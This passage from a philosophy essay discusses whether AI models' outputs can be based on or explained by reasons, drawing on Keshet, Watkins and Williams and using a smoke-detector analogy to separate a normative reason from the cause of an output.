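Keshet responds with the broader claim that even reasoning models only select statistically. A model may write out several solutions and settle on the most frequent one, but he denies that it recognises them as competing reasons. He argues this partly on the grounds that sampling plays no role in training. That is true when a model learns to predict the next word in existing text, but not in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own sampled outputs. His description of selection by frequency or an outside score also doesn't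 obviously fit Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, which appears to drop a blocked route because it is blocked. Keshet could answer that comparing routes is still not the same as recognising a reason as a reason. He and his opponents may then agree about what the agent does and disagree only about whether that is enough for its outputs to be based on reasons.

Even if models aren't agents, there could still be reasons for them to produce one output rather than another. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues against the standard view that only agents can have normative reasons. There are reasons, he says, for a smoke detector to sound when it is exposed to smoke and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. One argument for a restriction like the standard view's comes from Bernard Williams. As Sinclair (2016) explains in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the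 Possibility of Acting for those Reasons*, Williams held that someone has a normative reason to do something only if she could do it for that reason. If the same condition applied to machines, a machine that can't act for reasons couldn't have any.

If Watkins is right, an applicant can say that there was good reason for the model to approve her rather than refuse her, and mean it literally, without claiming that the model has beliefs or makes commitments. But a normative reason for an output need not be what produced it. Suppose an electrical fault sets off a smoke detector during a fire, and would have done so without the smoke. The smoke was a reason for the detector to sound, but it isn't why the detector sounded rather than staying silent. In a working detector, the smoke is both a reason to sound and the cause of the sound, and clearing the smoke would have kept the detector silent.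 We can establish that by experiment without deciding whether the detector had a reason of its own.
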